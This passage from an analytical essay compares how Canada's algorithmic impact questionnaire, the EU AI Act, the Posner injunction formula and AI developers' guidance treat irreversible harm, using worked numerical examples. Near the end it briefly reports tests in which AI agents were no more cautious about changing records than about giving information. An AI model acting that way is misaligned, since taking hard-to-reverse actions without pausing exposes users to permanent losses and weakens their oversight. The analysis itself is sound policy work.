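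The Secretariat's page gives a maximum score for each group of questions but not for each question. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a questionnaire completed with an older version of the tool, shows 1 point for "reversible" and 1 for "brief". If the four answers to each question are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the current tool uses the same values, an irreversible decision scores 3 points more than a reversible one, or 1.8% of the 169 available. An irreversible and perpetual effect scores 6 points more than a reversible and brief one, or 3.6%. Each level covers about 25 percentage points, so the two questions together raise a system's score by about a seventh of a level.

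Other features of the same system counted for more than reversibility. The department's software sorted old recalculations of unemployment benefits so that officers could concentrate on those likely to change a payment. It scored 4 points each for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other computer systems. Questions about data supplied 18 of its 30 points. According to World Privacy Forum (2024), the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. If the assumed values are right, the Secretariat gave more points to a connection to another computer system than to the difference between a reversible decision and an irreversible one.

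Points for reversibility can still change a system's level, but only if its score is near a boundary. If the maximum was 126, as on the Secretariat's earlier page, the department's 30 points came to 23.8%, just inside Level I. Answering "irreversible" and "perpetual" would have raised the score to 36, or 28.6%, which is in Level II. The system would then have needed an expert review, but it could still have made decisions without a human.

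The questionnaire adds the same number of points whether the irreversible effect is a lost parking permit or a deportation, whereas a weight adds more to a large loss than to a small one. It also counts permanence twice, under reversibility and duration, though at these values the double counting has little effect.

### When the descriptions changed, and why

The change came out of the directive's fourth review. In autumn 2024 the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed longer descriptions of the levels, covering the type of technology, the people affected and the sensitivity of the data. The stated aim was to match the descriptions to what the questionnaire assesses. The proposal kept reversibility, and the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) still described Level IV decisions as having "very high,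 irreversible and perpetual impacts".

The amended directive and updated questionnaire followed on 24 June 2025, according to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. Its summary of the changes mentions more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and more detailed questions about systems and their effects, but not reversibility. The Secretariat has therefore explained why it wanted fuller descriptions, but not why it made reversibility less prominent.

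The old descriptions appear to have overstated how much the scoring depended on reversibility. Under the earlier tool, the questions about impact carried at most 42 of 126 points. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them, including the question on reversibility, and no points elsewhere would have scored 33%, which is Level II. Under the current tool, it would score 52 of 169, or 31%, also Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows that irreversible and very serious effects alone have never been enough to put a system at Level IV. The new wording is more accurate, but the answer on reversibility still has little effect on the score.

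A department could fix this without any weight by making irreversibility a separate trigger, so that a system whose mistakes nobody can correct needs human decisions whatever its total score. But this trigger would ignore the size of the effects, so it would also apply to systems whose permanent effects are trivial. Requiring both high impact and poor reversibility would avoid that and be closer to what the 2023 descriptions implied.

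### The discount for safeguards

A second score, for mitigation, measures how well the department manages the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of the maximum 77 points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system has a risk score of 90. That is 53.3% of 169, so the system is at Level III and a human must make the final decision. With the deduction, the score falls to 76.5, or 45.3%, and the system drops to Level II. The 2023 directive allows Level II systems to make the final decision without a human, and the 2024 proposal kept that rule. The deduction has the same effect on any system with a risk score between 87 and 99.

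The deduction at this score is 13.5 points, more than four times the assumed difference between a reversible and an irreversible decision. Whether the deduction makes sense depends on which safeguards the department has in place. A good process for challenging decisions lowers L, the harm from a wrong decision, and better data improve the estimate of whether the decision is right. Consulting other departments may do neither. A department can miss 15 of the 77 points and still qualify, and the deduction is the same whichever points it misses. In the benefits assessment, a process for challenging decisions was worth only 2 points.

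The deduction also replaces review by a human decision-maker with audit records and bias tests. These help a department find patterns of error across thousands of cases, but a human may catch the error in one person's case before it takes effect. Records may be enough only if staff can correct a decision later.

### Answers that nobody knows

The current instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. If more severe answers score more points, a department that does not know whether it can undo its decisions should therefore call them reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classes for AI tools do the opposite and treat unrecognised actions as irreversible. Based on the earlier comparison of the two labelling mistakes, their approach is better when checking takes little effort. Peer reviewers may catch a wrong answer, but a system gets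 no peer review if its answers place it at Level I.

The benefits assessment shows that a department can give little support for its answers. Where the form asks for an explanation of the answers on reversibility and duration, the department describes how the software will reduce a backlog and let officers concentrate on important cases. It doesn't explain how anyone would reverse a mistake.

The information needed for an explanation appears elsewhere in the same document. In the worst case, the software classifies a claim as needing no change when the claimant is owed a higher benefit. Officers randomly check claims classified this way, and they do the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file. The mistake is therefore reversible if the claimant suspects it or the claim is in the sample. Otherwise it may last indefinitely, even though an officer could correct it with little effort.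 Because about 300,000 recalculations arrive in a normal year, the size of the sample matters more than the label "reversible".

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses reversibility to classify systems. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging this, including how reversible a system's outcomes are, how many people it could harm and how far they depend on its output.

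One criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Under the Act, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct or reverse.

If a company's software wrongly refuses someone disability benefits and the refusal damages their health or rights, the outcome is not easily reversible under Article 7(2), even if the company can later correct the refusal with one click.

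However, the limit gives the criterion little effect. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and any outcome that does such harm counts as hard to reverse. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a refusal that officials correct in a day from one that causes someone to lose their home. The Commission has to account for that difference under other criteria, such as the possible extent of the harm. A rule that compared losses would treat the two refusals very differently.

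Another criterion is whether existing law gives people an effective remedy, not counting claims for damages. Money paid afterwards therefore does not count in a system's favour. This suits losses that money cannot replace, but it suits an overcharge less well, since a refund would put that right.

Like the Canadian directive, the Act subjects high-risk systems to scrutiny. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Article 14 requires that the person be able to ignore, override or reverse the output. Being able to reverse it can also lower L. The Commission uses the eleven criteria, none of which has a number attached, to choose which uses to regulate. The criteria don't guide a system's choice between actions.

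### Court orders before a trial

Judges have a rule that is much closer to the deletion threshold. A person who sues may ask the court for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that makes the other side do something, or stop doing it, until the trial. The judge must decide before hearing all the evidence, so either answer may turn out to be wrong. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued in *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978) that the judge should try to minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that a wrong answer would cause. In 1986, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, the American judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula. The court should grant the injunction if

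P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

Here P is the probability that the person asking for the order will win at trial. H₁ is the irreparable harm to that person if the court wrongly refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court wrongly grants the order. Harm is irreparable if the final judgment can't make up for it. Rearranging gives

P > H₂ / (H₁ + H₂)

This has the same form as the threshold L/(L + M) for deleting an account.

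Suppose an online shop sues a platform that plans to close its account, and asks the court to order the platform to keep the account open until the trial. If the platform closes the account, the shop will lose $300,000 before the trial. It could recover $200,000 of this as damages but could never prove the other $100,000, which comes from customers who leave. Keeping the account open would cost the platform $40,000 that it could not recover. Granting the order minimizes expected irreparable harm if the shop's chance of winning is above 40/140, or 28.6%. If the chance is 30%, the expected irreparable harm is $30,000 from refusing the order and $28,000 from granting it, so the court should grant it even though the shop will probably lose.

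The formula counts irreparable harm at its estimated size, with no weight above 1, and leaves out harm that the trial can repair. It also takes learning into account, since the trial will reveal who was right and the judge needs to consider only harm that the trial would come too late to repair.

American courts can reduce H₂ as well as estimate it. Federal rules generally require the person who obtains the order to provide security, which pays the other side if the order proves wrong. If the shop puts up $25,000, the platform's irreparable harm falls to $15,000 and the threshold to 13%. Designers can similarly reduce irreparable harm by adding a backup or a compensation fund.

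### Objections to the formula

Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the 1986 case, objected to turning a flexible judgement into a formula. He feared that lawyers would present guesses as measurements. The example partly supports him, because the threshold falls from 44% to 17% as the estimate of the shop's irreparable harm rises from $50,000 to $200,000. But a judge who uses no formula still has to make the same comparison, and may not notice how much it depends on one uncertain figure.

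Leaving out repairable harm is harder to defend, because damages only move the shop's $200,000 loss to the platform. If the loss is real waste, such as spoiled stock, a wrongful closure costs the two sides $300,000 in total, and a court minimising total losses would use a threshold of 40/340, or 11.8%. The total loss is smaller if the lost sales go to other shops. An automated system that ignored every loss its operator would later compensate could make the same mistake on a large scale.

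The formula also includes only harms. Legal scholar Douglas Lichtman's *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues that a wrong ruling can bring gains that nobody has to give back, and that courts should consider these too. If a wrongful order costs the platform $40,000 but lets the shop keep $25,000 in profit, the net loss is $15,000. Someone who thinks the shop had no right to that profit will not want to subtract it.

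A more basic disagreement concerns small probabilities. If the shop stood to lose $1 million permanently, the threshold would fall below 4%, and the court would restrain a platform that was 96% likely to be in the right. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and marine mammals, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to succeed and that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Lower courts have disagreed about how far a very large harm can still make up for a weaker case.

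Requiring that harm be likely protects less against rare disasters than using expected value does. A 20% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000, five times the platform's certain cost of $40,000, but a court could refuse the order because the loss is unlikely. The requirement makes more sense as a limit on the court's power over people who have probably done nothing wrong. An automated system that freezes accounts has a similar power, so its operator might also set a minimum probability of wrongdoing, however large the possible harm. Checking a backup before deleting a file doesn't restrict anyone's rights, so a minimum probability would only make an agent ignore unlikely but permanent losses.

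### Guidance from AI developers

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its AI models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should consider how severe and how reversible a potential harm would be, how likely it is, and how many people it would affect. Reversibility is therefore part of how Claude judges the badness of an outcome, but the constitution gives no number for it and so doesn't settle whether a permanent harm should count for more than its duration implies. A model that had already judged a harm severe because it was permanent could count permanence twice.

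For long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision, the constitution mainly recommends scrutiny. It notes that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time and suggests ways to avoid this, such as continuing to work while making choices clear and reversible. It recommends special caution before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile then.

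This is close to the argument from the value of information. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one of which permanently deletes data, and each request for approval carries a penalty of 0.3. Asking at every step gives a total penalty of 15, compared with 0.3 for asking only before the deletion. This reduction depends on Claude recognising the destructive step and the user reading the one remaining request. The user should be more likely to read it when there are fewer requests, because approval easily becomes a habit.

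OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, covers reversibility in its guidance on the side effects of an assistant's actions. Its 2025 versions tell the assistant to be particularly careful with actions that are hard to reverse, to prefer less disruptive methods and to keep the user informed about side effects. Choosing a reversible method lowers L before the assistant needs to ask anything. For example, an assistant that moves files to a recoverable folder can often skip a question it would have to ask before erasing them.

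Both documents leave the model to judge what is reversible, for whom and for how long. That flexibility helps with cases such as emails, where the same tool can cause a trivial mistake or a permanent one, but an operator can't tell from either document whether an agent will stop before a particular deletion. In tests, agents held back from changing records no more often than from giving information, which suggests that written guidance is not enough. An operator who needs a guarantee has to enforce the pause outside the model, for instance by withholding permission to erase files until a person approves.
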